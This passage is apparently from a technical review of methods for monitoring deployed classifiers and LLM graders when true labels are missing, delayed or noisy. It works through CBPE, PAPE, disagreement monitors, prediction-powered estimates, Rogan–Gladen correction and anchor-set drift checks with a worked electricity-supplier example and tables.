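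Each new message then has a known chance of being misclassified, 20% with a high score and 5% with a low one. If a fifth of new messages score high, the estimated risk is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8%. If two-fifths score high, it is 11%. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kuberski and colleagues, 2024) calls this method confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) and proves that the error of an accuracy estimate is at most the average calibration error, the gap between the calibrated probabilities and the true ones.

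CBPE thus assumes that messages with a given score are urgent as often as they were in the test set. When the storm doubles the share of urgent messages, high-scoring messages are urgent 91% of the time and low-scoring ones 12% of the time. CBPE still uses the test-set rates of 80% and 5%, so it estimates a risk of about 10.3% when the true risk is 11%.

### Reweighting for covariate shift

Covariate shift can also change what a score means, even if every message has the same correct answer as before. Suppose the test set had 200 messages from the phone app and 800 emails, and the classifier gets 16% of app messages and 6% of emails wrong. Later, the app's share of messages rises from 20% to 60%. A fifth of each kind still get high scores, so CBPE still estimates a risk of 8%, but the true risk is now 12%.

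Białek and colleagues' own method, probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), corrects for this in three steps:

1. Train a second classifier to tell new messages from test messages. If it gives a test message probability p of being new, the message gets the weight p/(1 − p), multiplied by the number of test messages over the number of new ones.
2. Refit the calibrator on the test set with these weights.
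3. Apply the new calibrator to the new messages and average the chances of a mistake, as in CBPE.

In the example, app messages are three times as common as before and emails half as common, so their weights are 3 and 0.5.

| Test messages | Number | Mistakes | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score, app | 40 | 16 | 3 | 120 | 48 |
| High score, email | 160 | 24 | 0.5 | 80 | 12 |
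| Low score, app | 160 | 16 | 3 | 480 | 48 |
| Low score, email | 640 | 24 | 0.5 | 320 | 12 |

After weighting, high-scoring messages have a 30% chance (60/200) of being a mistake, and low-scoring messages have a 7.5% chance (60/800). The estimate becomes 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 7.5% = 12%, which is correct.

PAPE assumes pure covariate shift, so it would fail under the regulator's new rule. It also needs test data from every region of the input space from which the model now receives inputs. A test set from before the app's launch contains no app messages for PAPE to weight more heavily.

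Białek and colleagues compared the methods on US census data from 2015 to 2018, with five prediction tasks in each of the 50 states. They trained five kinds of classifier on the 2015 data, used the 2016 data as the labeled reference, and estimated performance on later batches of 2,000 records. They excluded small datasets and useless models, which left 959 dataset-model combinations. The table gives errors as multiples of the random variation expected in a batch of 2,000. F1 combines recall, the share of positive cases the model finds, with precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct. Importance weighting applies the same weights as PAPE directly to the losses on the reference data.

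| Estimate | Accuracy, average error | Accuracy, root-mean-square error | F1, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference score, unchanged | 1.62 | 2.88 | 2.53 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.75 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 1.28 | 0.90 |

Sampling noise alone would produce an average error of about 0.8, so all three methods remove most of the avoidable error in estimating accuracy. PAPE is only slightly better than CBPE on average. For a model with an 8% error rate, one unit is about 0.6 percentage points, so PAPE's advantage is less than 0.1 points. The root-mean-square errors differ more, so PAPE makes fewer large errors.

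The later data came from the same survey and states, only one or two years on, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger shifts. The work comes from NannyML, which develops monitoring software. PAPE also gives no margin of error for its estimates, so an operator can't yet use it within a false-alarm budget.

### Predicting which cases the model gets wrong

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues) replaces the missing labels with a second model that predicts the first one's errors. The method relies on the second model only to separate large errors from small ones, not to estimate their size. It flags a case when the predicted error exceeds a cut-off, which is chosen on labeled data to catch the most real errors while keeping false flags to at most, say, 20% of flagged cases.

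Suppose the supplier's error predictor flags 7% of test messages. Of all test messages, 5.6% are flagged mistakes and 1.4% are false flags, so the predictor catches 70% of the classifier's 8% mistakes. In deployment the supplier sees only the share of flagged messages, but it can reason as follows:

share of mistakes ≥ share flagged − share falsely flagged ≥ share flagged − 1.4%

The last step relies on Amoukou and colleagues' central assumption that false flags, averaged over the deployment so far, are no more common than in the test set. If this holds and flags rise to 15% of messages, at least 13.6% of messages must be mistakes. To allow for sampling noise, the monitor follows Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure, using a confidence sequence for the flagged share. Under the assumption, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within its limit.

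The guarantee doesn't cover detection. The supplier's alarm threshold is a 10% error rate, and the predictor catches only 70% of mistakes. If that share stays the same, no amount of data can trigger an alarm until the true error rate exceeds 10%/0.7, or about 14.3%. The predictor uses only inputs, so it would miss the regulator's new rule altogether.

To test the cut-offs, Amoukou and colleagues trained models on four datasets after removing most cases on one side of a feature's median, or a whole category. They then gradually added the missing cases back. The error predictors were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variance in the errors. Even so, the share of flags that were false almost always stayed below 25% after the shift, though it sometimes reached 40%. The predictors flagged 40% to 90% of the large errors.

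This setup favours the method, because removing part of the data concentrates the model's errors in an easily recognised group. A stable share of false flags among all flags also doesn't show that the assumption holds. If the supplier's flags rise from 7% to 15% of messages and a fifth of them are still false, false flags rise from 1.4% to 3% of messages. The mistakes the predictor misses provide some margin against false alarms. Amoukou and colleagues say that the assumption need not hold exactly and that realistic shifts violate it only slightly.

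### Watching for disagreement between models

Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen and colleagues' Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M) uses this disagreement as a warning that performance may have deteriorated.

The last layer of a D3M network produces a probability distribution over scores instead of a single set of scores. The monitor samples from this distribution to get alternative predictions for a batch of cases. It measures how often each alternative disagrees with the deployed model and keeps the highest rate. Before deployment, it repeats this on many batches of familiar data to establish the usual range of highest rates. During deployment, it raises an alarm if a new batch's highest rate would rank in, say, the top 10% of those rates.

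If the rule for correct answers is unchanged and the model's error has risen, some model that fits the old data well, such as the rule itself, must disagree with the deployed model more than before. But more disagreement doesn't necessarily mean more error. Nguyen and colleagues state that it does if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, and ε is a limit on the models' error on the old data. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. Disagreement between two fixed models is an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ, and no real shift can meet the condition. A D3M alarm therefore means that the model's performance has become uncertain, which is weaker than evidence that it has fallen.

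Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets where performance is known to fall: heart disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected set of everyday photographs, and tissue slides from different hospitals. With batches of 50 cases and a 10% false-alarm level, D3M detected 69%, 74% and 99% of the shifts, respectively. Detectron, an older disagreement method, detected 82%, 83% and 96%, but it needs the training data and further training during deployment. D3M's detection rate on the heart data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs.

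They also monitored a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. When they trained it on data from before 2018, its performance hardly changed in later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained it on adults aged 18 to 52 and then monitored it on data with growing shares of other age groups, its performance fell clearly and every method detected the shift.

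The 10% false-alarm rate applies to each batch, so a supplier that ran D3M weekly would expect about five false alarms a year. D3M also has no tolerance and doesn't estimate the risk, so the supplier can't tell from an alarm whether the error rate has passed 10%.

### Correcting many proxy labels with a few true ones

A few true labels remove the need to trust the proxy. Prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM), the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses an auxiliary model to label many cases and a small set of true labels to correct it. At each time step, its estimate of the risk is

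R̂ₜ = η × (average proxy loss on the unlabeled cases) + (average true loss on the labeled cases) − η × (average proxy loss on the labeled cases)

The proxy loss is the loss the deployed model would have if the auxiliary model's labels were correct. The number η sets how much the estimate relies on those labels.

Suppose the supplier has 200 labeled messages and 3,000 unlabeled ones in a week, and sets η to 1. According to the auxiliary model, the classifier got 15% of the unlabeled messages and 13% of the labeled ones wrong. The reviewer found mistakes in 10% of the labeled ones, so the auxiliary model's figure for them was 3 points too high. The corrected estimate is 15% + 10% − 13% = 12%.

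A poor auxiliary model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, as long as both groups of messages come from the same distribution. In that case the expected proxy loss is the same in both groups. It appears in the estimate once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and leaves the true risk.

Zhang and colleagues' false-alarm guarantee has several conditions, although they call it assumption-free. The labeled and unlabeled cases must come from the same distribution at each step, which in practice means choosing the labeled ones at random. If the reviewer grades only the messages that look difficult, the proxy losses no longer cancel. Methods that select the most useful cases to label therefore need a further correction. The labels must also be correct, and the operator must set η from earlier data only, so that it doesn't depend on the cases it is applied to.

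The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the true and proxy losses. With the best η, the variance of the estimate from n labeled and N unlabeled cases is 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N) times the variance from the labels alone. At a correlation of 0.7, the supplier's 200 labels would give as precise an estimate as about 370 labels alone. The monitor can't use all of this gain, because with η at 1 a single step's estimate can range from −1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, and the confidence sequence has to allow for the wider range. A weak auxiliary model can therefore delay the alarm.

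In tests by Zhang and colleagues, PPRM raised alarms only slightly earlier than a monitor that used labels alone. Each step supplied one labeled and 15 unlabeled cases, and the allowed chance of a false alarm was 25%, far more than the 5% typical elsewhere. In a test with increasingly noisy images, the risk passed the alarm threshold at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm around step 760, the labels-only monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas raised one around step 800, and a monitor with no labels raised none. When the deployed model supplied its own proxy labels, PPRM again raised an alarm around step 760, compared with around 790 for labels alone.

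In another test, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The risk exceeded the threshold at step 280, and the alarms came around steps 500 and 530. A stronger auxiliary model gave earlier alarms. With η fixed at 1, the average alarm came at step 528 with the weakest model, hardly earlier than with labels alone, and at step 461 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Adjusting η from recent data moved these averages to 509 and 450.

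### Labels that arrive late or only for some cases

Labels often arrive late. A bank may learn only weeks later that a payment was fraudulent. If the delay is unrelated to the case, the labels that have arrived give an accurate but outdated estimate of performance.

Selective labeling causes larger errors in performance estimates. Suppose engineers report the correct class of every message sent to them, while a reviewer checks a random 10% of the messages in the routine queue. Out of 1,000 messages, the classifier sends 200 to the engineers, 40 of which are not urgent. The other 800 go to the queue, including 40 urgent ones, and the reviewer sees about 80 of them, about 4 of which are urgent. The error rate among the 280 labeled messages is 44/280, or 15.7%, almost twice the true 8%. Recall on the labeled messages is 160/164, or 98%, but the classifier catches only 80% of all urgent messages.

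Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by counting each reviewed message ten times, because the reviewer sees one in ten. That restores both true figures. Without the random check, the supplier couldn't tell a queue with 40 urgent messages from one with 400.

*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels and Distribution Shifts* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) describes a monitor that handles late and selected labels together. The monitor keeps a running confusion matrix, a table that counts cases by correct class and predicted class. A case without a label enters the table as fractions. For example, a message that went to an engineer and has a calibrated 80% probability of being urgent counts as 0.8 of a correct urgent decision and 0.2 of a false one. If the label arrives later, the monitor replaces the fractions with the true result.

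This is CBPE applied only to the unlabeled cases, so calibration error again determines the bias. The monitor fits its calibration to the labels that have arrived, so it needs some labels from every range of scores, and among cases with the same score, whether a label arrives must not depend on the correct answer. If labels take longer to arrive than the monitor's time window, the table contains only estimates from the model's calibrated scores.

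Prati and de Faria tested this on 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent, and on 148,517 records of network traffic, about half of them attacks. The data were real, but they simulated the delays and the selection. The monitor received the labels of all the cases the model accepted and 10% of those it flagged. This is the reverse of the supplier's situation, so recall computed from the labeled cases is too low. The table gives the bias in percentage points, averaged over 15 runs. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the model accepts.

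| Stream | Measure | Labeled cases only | Inverse-probability weighting | Fractional counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, no delay | Recall | −42.6 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Card fraud, average delay of 300 cases | Recall | −41.6 | −0.4 | −14.0 |
| Network attacks, no delay | Recall | −23.5 | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| Network attacks, no delay | Specificity | +3.6 | 0.0 | −7.4 |
| Network attacks, no delay | Precision | −0.1 | −0.1 | −8.9 |

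Fractional counts corrected the recall estimates well in two of the three cases, but made the estimates of specificity and precision less accurate than no correction. In one run on the attack data, the monitor gave unlabeled flagged cases an average attack probability of 86%, when 96% of them were attacks. Uncalibrated scores caused far larger errors. On the fraud data, they produced an estimated F1 of 0.95 when the true value was 0.01, because the monitor counted nearly every flagged payment as fraud.

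Inverse-probability weighting did better throughout, and an operator who runs a random audit knows the selection probabilities it requires. But its estimates are noisy when labels are few. When the monitor gradually discounted old fraud cases, it retained the equivalent of about 1.7 frauds, and the weighted recall was off by 29 points on average, with a standard deviation of 41. In a simulated credit stream with a short memory, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for fractional counts and 14 for inverse-probability weighting. However, the probabilities in that simulation were close to the true ones by design.

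A label delay that depends on the correct answer can also bias performance estimates. In the credit simulation, positive cases took about 60 steps to confirm and negative cases about 5, and every label eventually arrived. Recall computed from the labeled cases alone was almost unbiased, but fractional counts overstated recall by 5.5 points because the early labels came mostly from negative cases, which distorted the calibration.

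### Measures that don't depend on class frequency

Recall and specificity each describe one class, so label shift leaves them unchanged. During the storm, the supplier's classifier still catches 80% of urgent messages and leaves 95% of routine ones in the queue, while its precision rises from 80% to 91%. Prati and de Faria use this to separate a change in class frequencies from a change in how the model treats each class. With π as the share of urgent messages,

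risk = π × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)

The supplier needs all three quantities. A monitor of recall and specificity alone would miss the storm, although the storm is a harmful shift.

An average of past recall can still depend on class frequency if recall has changed, because periods with many urgent messages carry more weight. Prati and de Faria therefore update recall only when a positive case arrives and specificity only when a negative one does. With more than two classes, the specificity of one class depends on the relative frequencies of the others, so they track how often the model predicts each class for cases of each true class.

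In simulations with a 5% false-alarm limit, label shift caused no extra false alarms in a detector built this way, but it raised the chance of a false alarm by up to 70 percentage points in DDM, an older detector that monitors the error rate. The new detector found a 20-point fall in specificity in 86% of runs, but an equal fall in recall in only 53%. Its ability to detect a fall in recall depends on how many positive cases arrive. It found the fall in 19% of short runs when about 25 positive cases arrived after the change, and in 85% when about 250 did.

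The detector also worked on four real datasets when Prati and de Faria drew the cases at random within each class. When they kept electricity-market and airline records in their original order, the detector raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs. Successive cases in those records resemble one another, and the inputs within each class drift over time. Correcting for the resemblance removed only some of the detector's false alarms and greatly reduced its power to detect real changes.

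## Errors in labels, graders and sensors

Inverse-probability weighting and prediction-powered correction both rely on true labels. In practice a person or another model produces those labels, and both make mistakes. Suppose the electricity supplier installs a better classifier, with a true error rate of 2%, and has a language model grade 10,000 of its decisions a month. The grader reads each message and flags the decision if the queue seems wrong.

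### From the measured error rate to the true one

A grader's sensitivity is the share of the classifier's mistakes that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct decisions that it passes. Suppose this grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. Out of 10,000 decisions, it flags 180 of the 200 mistakes and 294 of the 9,800 correct decisions. The dashboard shows 474 flags, or 4.7% of decisions, which is more than twice the true error rate of 2%.

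Write R for the true error rate, M for the measured one, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. Then

M = Se × R + (1 − Sp) × (1 − R)

Solving for R gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

R = (M + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the supplier, this is (4.74% − 3%) / 0.87 = 2%.

Without the correction, the measured rate is right only if missed mistakes and false flags are equally common. For this grader, that happens at a true error rate of about 23%. The dashboard overstates true rates below that level and understates those above it. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) derives the same condition for models trained on faulty labels and notes that a larger sample does not remove the bias.

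The grader's bias therefore changes with the risk, even if the grader stays the same. If the classifier's error rate rose from 2% to 8%, the measured rate would rise by 5.2 points instead of 6.

The correction also fails if the grader changes. Suppose an update raises its false flags from 3% to 4% of correct decisions. The measured rate becomes 5.7%, and the old correction turns this into 3.1%, although the classifier still has an error rate of 2%. A false-flag rate of 4.8% would make the corrected rate about 2 points too high, which is the supplier's whole tolerance. A change in sensitivity matters much less when mistakes are rare. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, the corrected rate would fall only from 2% to 1.8%.

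Wrong reference labels can distort recall far more than they distort the error rate. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, which then serve as the correct answers for testing a diagnostic model. In one simulation, 1,000 of 10,000 patients have the disease and the diagnostic model is perfect. A labeler with 90% specificity wrongly marks 900 healthy patients as ill. The diagnostic model then appears to find only 1,000 of 1,900 cases, a recall of 53%. (The abstract gives the labeler's specificity as 95%, but the results and the arithmetic support 90%.)

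### Why the correction needs many validated cases

The denominator of the correction, Se + Sp − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags correct and incorrect decisions equally often. Dividing by J magnifies every random error in the numerator, and sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose experts validate a sample containing n₁ mistakes and n₀ correct decisions, and the grader alone checks another n decisions. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

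[M(1 − M)/n + R² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − R)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀] / J²

If the supplier's experts validate 1,000 randomly chosen decisions, they will find about 20 mistakes and 980 correct decisions. With 10,000 more decisions graded, the corrected rate has a standard deviation of 0.68 percentage points, a third of the rate. About 82% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity and only 5% from uncertainty about sensitivity. Grading a million decisions instead of 10,000 would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.63 percentage points.

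The experts could also ignore the grader and count the mistakes in their own sample. The table compares this with the correction and with two versions of the prediction-powered estimate, in which η is the weight on the grader's verdicts.

| Estimate of the 2% error rate | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 0.68 |
| Prediction-powered, η = 1 | 0.59 |
| Experts' 1,000 labels alone | 0.44 |
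| Prediction-powered, best η | 0.37 |

If the supplier has fresh expert labels, it would do better to discard the grader's verdicts than to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to them. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out when the corrected estimate has a lower variance than an estimate from the expert labels alone. To meet this condition, a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right more than 85% of the time even when half the answers are wrong, and more than 98% of the time when 2% are wrong. They tested seven language models as graders on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

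A very small validation sample can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one film catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The margin of error also has to include uncertainty about the grader's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this by repeatedly resampling both the papers and the error rates, which come from 164 validated pairs of review items. The correction is applied to 65,704 pairs, on the assumption that the grader is equally accurate throughout.

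### Comparing the estimators

Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that the table's ranking of the grader-based estimates holds in general. For large samples and an imperfect grader, Rogan–Gladen always has higher variance than the prediction-powered estimate with η = 1. For yes-or-no labels, the best η gives the lowest variance any standard estimator can achieve. Maximum likelihood, which fits the error rate, sensitivity and specificity together, does equally well.

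They then tested the estimators on human votes from Chatbot Arena, using three pairs of models with 414 to 494 comparisons each. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as graders, and a random 10% of the votes served as the validation sample. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% confidence intervals for a model's win rate had these average widths:

| Estimator | Width of interval, in points |
|---|---|
| Prediction-powered with tuned η, or maximum likelihood | 27–30 |
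| Prediction-powered, η = 1 | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but only because they covered most of the possible range. Without correction, some graders' intervals never contained it. The graders were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, and they seem to have added no precision, since an ordinary interval from about 45 human votes alone would be roughly 25 points wide.

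Chen and colleagues assume that the validation sample comes from the same data as the cases to be graded, and they leave distribution shift to future work. This matters in long-term monitoring because an operator may want to reuse old labels. Suppose the supplier's classifier deteriorates from 2% to 6% after the validation, while the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The measured rate becomes 8.2%, and the old Rogan–Gladen correction still gives the correct 6%. The prediction-powered estimate with η = 1 subtracts the old average difference and gives 5.5%. With the η that was best at validation, it gives only 3.2%, because it relies heavily on the experts' outdated labels.

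Lee and colleagues show this advantage of Rogan–Gladen in simulations, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirms it in a comparison with a method that calibrates the grader's scores. When the share of correct answers in the validation sample was about 20 points too low or too high, the calibration method was off by 14 points, while Rogan–Gladen was off by less than 1 point on average. Without such a mismatch, the calibration method's intervals were nine times narrower than Rogan–Gladen's. The prediction-powered estimate is therefore the better choice for an operator with a fresh random sample of expert labels. Rogan–Gladen is useful when the labels are old but the grader's error rates still apply.

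Those error rates can change even if the grader doesn't. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the same graders check two models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models estimated that it was 33 points less accurate (95% interval 19 to 49).

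A supplier that replaces its classifier but keeps the old correction takes the same risk, and further validation of the old classifier would not reduce it. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about an audit of 288 cases applied to 300 others: a larger audit would narrow the interval, but the correction would still assume that the error rates carry over to the other cases.

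### Measuring rare policy violations

Pinterest estimates every day what share of its users' views go to content that breaks a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had been running for over a year. The system samples items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score, and a language model labels them. Inverse-probability weighting then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling. Violations were 6 to 11 times more common in these samples than in samples drawn by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to a policy's average share of violating views.

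For such rare events, false flags are the main source of bias. If 0.1% of views go to violations and the labeler catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of other views, the measured share is 0.19%, nearly double the true one. Correcting this requires a precise estimate of the false-flag rate. To estimate a rate of 0.1% with a standard deviation of a tenth of its value, reviewers need to find about 100 false flags, which means checking about 100,000 harmless items. Dobi and colleagues therefore base the size of their validation samples on the number of harmless items.

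The validation sample also has to reflect what users see. Suppose popular items make up 1% of harmless content but receive half of its views, and the labeler wrongly flags 0.5% of them and 0.1% of the rest. The false-flag rate is then 0.10% per item but 0.30% per view. Dobi and colleagues therefore draw and weight the validation sample in the same way as the main sample.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate because the correction adds noise. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeler's bias approaches the smallest change the system can detect. The supplier's grader easily meets the first condition, since its 3% false-flag rate is nearly two-thirds of the measured rate of 4.7%.

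Because label errors tend to push the estimated violation rate up when violations are rare, Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect. It labels the same items again and sends policy experts the violations that most influence the estimate. If the experts find that the labeler was biased, the company updates the error rates and recalculates the affected days. Dobi and colleagues report that on many policies, labeling quality and changes in topics cause more day-to-day variation than sampling noise does, so a larger sample alone would not help. They keep the actual violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the correction changes them.

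Recall varies widely between labelers. On one policy, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points lower than a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points higher. A majority vote of three human reviewers also had 3.3 points higher recall than one reviewer, so a single person's labels are imperfect too.

### Telling a changed grader from a changed model

A provider may update a language model without telling the customers who use it as a grader. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a method for telling whether a fall in scores comes from the monitored system or the grader. The method uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of items that people have already scored. These items never change, so if the grader's scores for them change, the grader must have changed.

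Before monitoring starts, the grader scores every anchor, and the operator records the average gap between its scores and the human ones. During monitoring, the current grader re-scores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals. With all scores between 0 and 1, the gap is

g = (grader's score − human score + 1) / 2

An e-process tracks the wealth of a gambler who bets that the average gap has moved away from its starting value g₀. To detect a more lenient grader, each re-scoring multiplies this wealth by 1 + λ(g − g₀), where λ is the size of the bet and depends only on earlier results. A second bet tests for a stricter grader. In Li's main experiment, the grader scored five qualities of each answer, with two bets on each, ten in total. Each bet has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 100 by luck, so an alarm at that level limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm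 to 10%.

Another e-process monitors the scores of new items for a fall in quality. A cheap grader scores every item and a stronger one scores a sample, which corrects the cheap scores. If the strong grader becomes stricter, this main monitor can raise an alarm although the system is as good as before. The guard-window rule decides between the explanations:

- If the anchor alarm comes first, or no more than W items after the main alarm, the grader has changed.
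- If the main alarm comes and no anchor alarm follows within W items, the system has changed.
- If neither alarm comes, the rule reports no change.

Li tested the method on two public datasets, one of assistants' answers and one of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with a change after item 300, and each condition had 60 runs. The strong grader re-scored one of the 200 anchors after every fifth item.

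In the first test, a newer and more lenient model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the assistants' answers, the anchors detected the change in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 items, or about 100 re-scorings. On the summaries, they detected it in 50 of 60 runs. With only 50 anchors and a re-scoring every 20 items, they detected it in four of 60 runs on each dataset. No run attributed the change to the system, but this is weak evidence for the guard-window rule because the main monitor detects only falling scores, and a lenient grader raises them.

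A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test. On the assistants' answers, the rule attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs with a guard window of 300 items, compared with 91 with a window of 50. On the summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more, the rule did so in all 120 runs (the text gives 240, but the detailed results list 120).

In half of these runs, the system had also become worse. Li counts "grader" as the right answer there too, because a changed grader makes the main alarm unreliable. Those runs account for 53 of the 110 successes, and in each of the 53 the operator would still have had to discover that the system had become worse. When only the system became worse, the rule identified this in 41 of 60 runs on the assistants' answers, missed it in 17, and wrongly attributed it to the grader in two.

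The anchors have to detect a change in the grader before the main monitor reacts to it. In a test with a simulated stricter grader, 50 anchors and a re-scoring every 20 items, the rule misclassified the grader change as a system change in 48 of 60 runs. A longer guard window reduces this risk, but the operator must wait longer before concluding that the system has changed. A window of 300 items is a quarter of Li's stream.

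Li also ran an ordinary rolling z-test on the same anchor scores, comparing recent gaps with the starting value at the 5% level after every re-scoring. It raised false alarms in 75% of the streams of assistants' answers in which nothing changed, compared with 3% for the e-process. In 16 of 60 runs with a change, the z-test raised its alarm before the change happened.

Li measures cost relative to having the strong grader score every item:

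| Part of the monitor | Relative cost |
|---|---|
| Cheap grader on every item | 0.125 |
| Strong grader on 30% of items | 0.30 |
| One anchor re-scored every five items | 0.20 |

The total is about 0.63. Li reports 0.64 with a guard window of 50 items and 0.68 to 0.71 with a window of 300. A cheaper setup costs 0.21 but misses most real drops in quality. These figures exclude the cost of the human scores for the anchors, which the datasets already contained.

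### What frozen items cannot show

A change in the anchor scores shows that the grader has changed, but the grader can also become less accurate on current data while those scores stay the same. Suppose the supplier's app starts to accept photographs, and a fifth of all messages soon include one. The grader still flags 3% of correct decisions on ordinary messages, but 8% of those on messages with photographs. Its overall false-flag rate is now 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 8% = 4%, so the old correction again gives an error rate of 3.1%.

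The anchors date from before the change and contain no photographs, so their scores stay the same. If the main monitor raises an alarm, the guard-window rule will attribute it to the classifier. Li proves that a change in incoming items can't affect the anchors, so the anchors also can't reveal a grader error caused by such a change. Li's experiments did not test this case, because they changed the grader's version or instructions, or shifted its scores artificially. Fiedler's biology results suggest that the danger is realistic, since the same grader was much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's.

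Only expert labels on current messages can reveal the problem, and it helps to look separately at the new kind, messages with photographs. In a random sample of 1,000 decisions, experts would find on average about 39 false flags instead of 29, a difference that could easily be chance. But among the 200 of these decisions that were on messages with photographs, they would find about 16 instead of 6.

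| What changed | Scores on frozen items | Expert labels on current items |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier makes more mistakes | Stay the same | Show more mistakes |
| The grader becomes stricter on everything | Move | Show more false flags |
| The grader misjudges a new kind of message | Stay the same | Show more false flags on that kind |

Small changes in the grader can also go undetected in the anchor set by chance. If an update makes the grader flag an extra 1% of correct decisions, a set of 196 correct decisions has about a 14% chance of containing none of the newly flagged ones. Re-scoring the same items more often would not reduce that chance.

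Anchors can also become outdated. If the regulator changes the rule for urgent messages and the supplier updates the grader's instructions, the grader's scores will differ from the old human scores even though the grader is right. Li recommends periodically relabeling the anchors by the current standard.

### Changed sensors and feature definitions

Errors can also enter through a model's inputs, or features. Gruber and colleagues distinguish the true state of the world, z, from the recorded value, x. The distribution of recorded values depends on both the states and the recording process:

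p(x) = Σ p(x | z) × p(z), summed over all states z

A real change in the world alters p(z), while a new sensor or feature definition alters p(x | z). Both can produce the same change in p(x), so an input monitor, which measures only p(x), cannot always distinguish them.

Suppose a classifier treats a message as urgent if the customer's electricity meter reports low voltage. At first the meters are accurate and report low voltage for 10% of messages. Of those messages, 65% are urgent, compared with 15% of the rest. In one scenario, the voltage really drops for another 10% of messages, and the new cases are urgent as often as the old ones. In another, a software update makes the meters report low voltage for another 10% of messages, chosen at random from those where the voltage is normal.

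| Scenario | Messages with low-voltage report | Urgent among these | True error rate | Estimate assuming covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Voltage really drops | 20% | 65% | 19% | 19% |
| Faulty software update | 20% | 40% | 24% | 19% |

The meter reports look the same in the last two scenarios, but after the faulty update, half of the low-voltage reports are false. This changes the relation between recorded inputs and correct answers, so it is not covariate shift. PAPE and other methods that reweight old labeled data would estimate an error rate of 19% in both scenarios, which is 5 percentage points too low after the update.

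Even a real change in the world may not be pure covariate shift if the sensor was always inaccurate. As low voltage becomes more common, a larger share of low-voltage reports are true, so a report becomes stronger evidence that a message is urgent.

Changing a feature's definition can have the same effect, even when nothing is faulty. If a feature counts a customer's complaints over the past 30 days and an engineer extends the period to 90 days, the counts rise even though customers complain no more than before. The classifier, which was trained on 30-day counts, may then treat many customers as if they complained unusually often.

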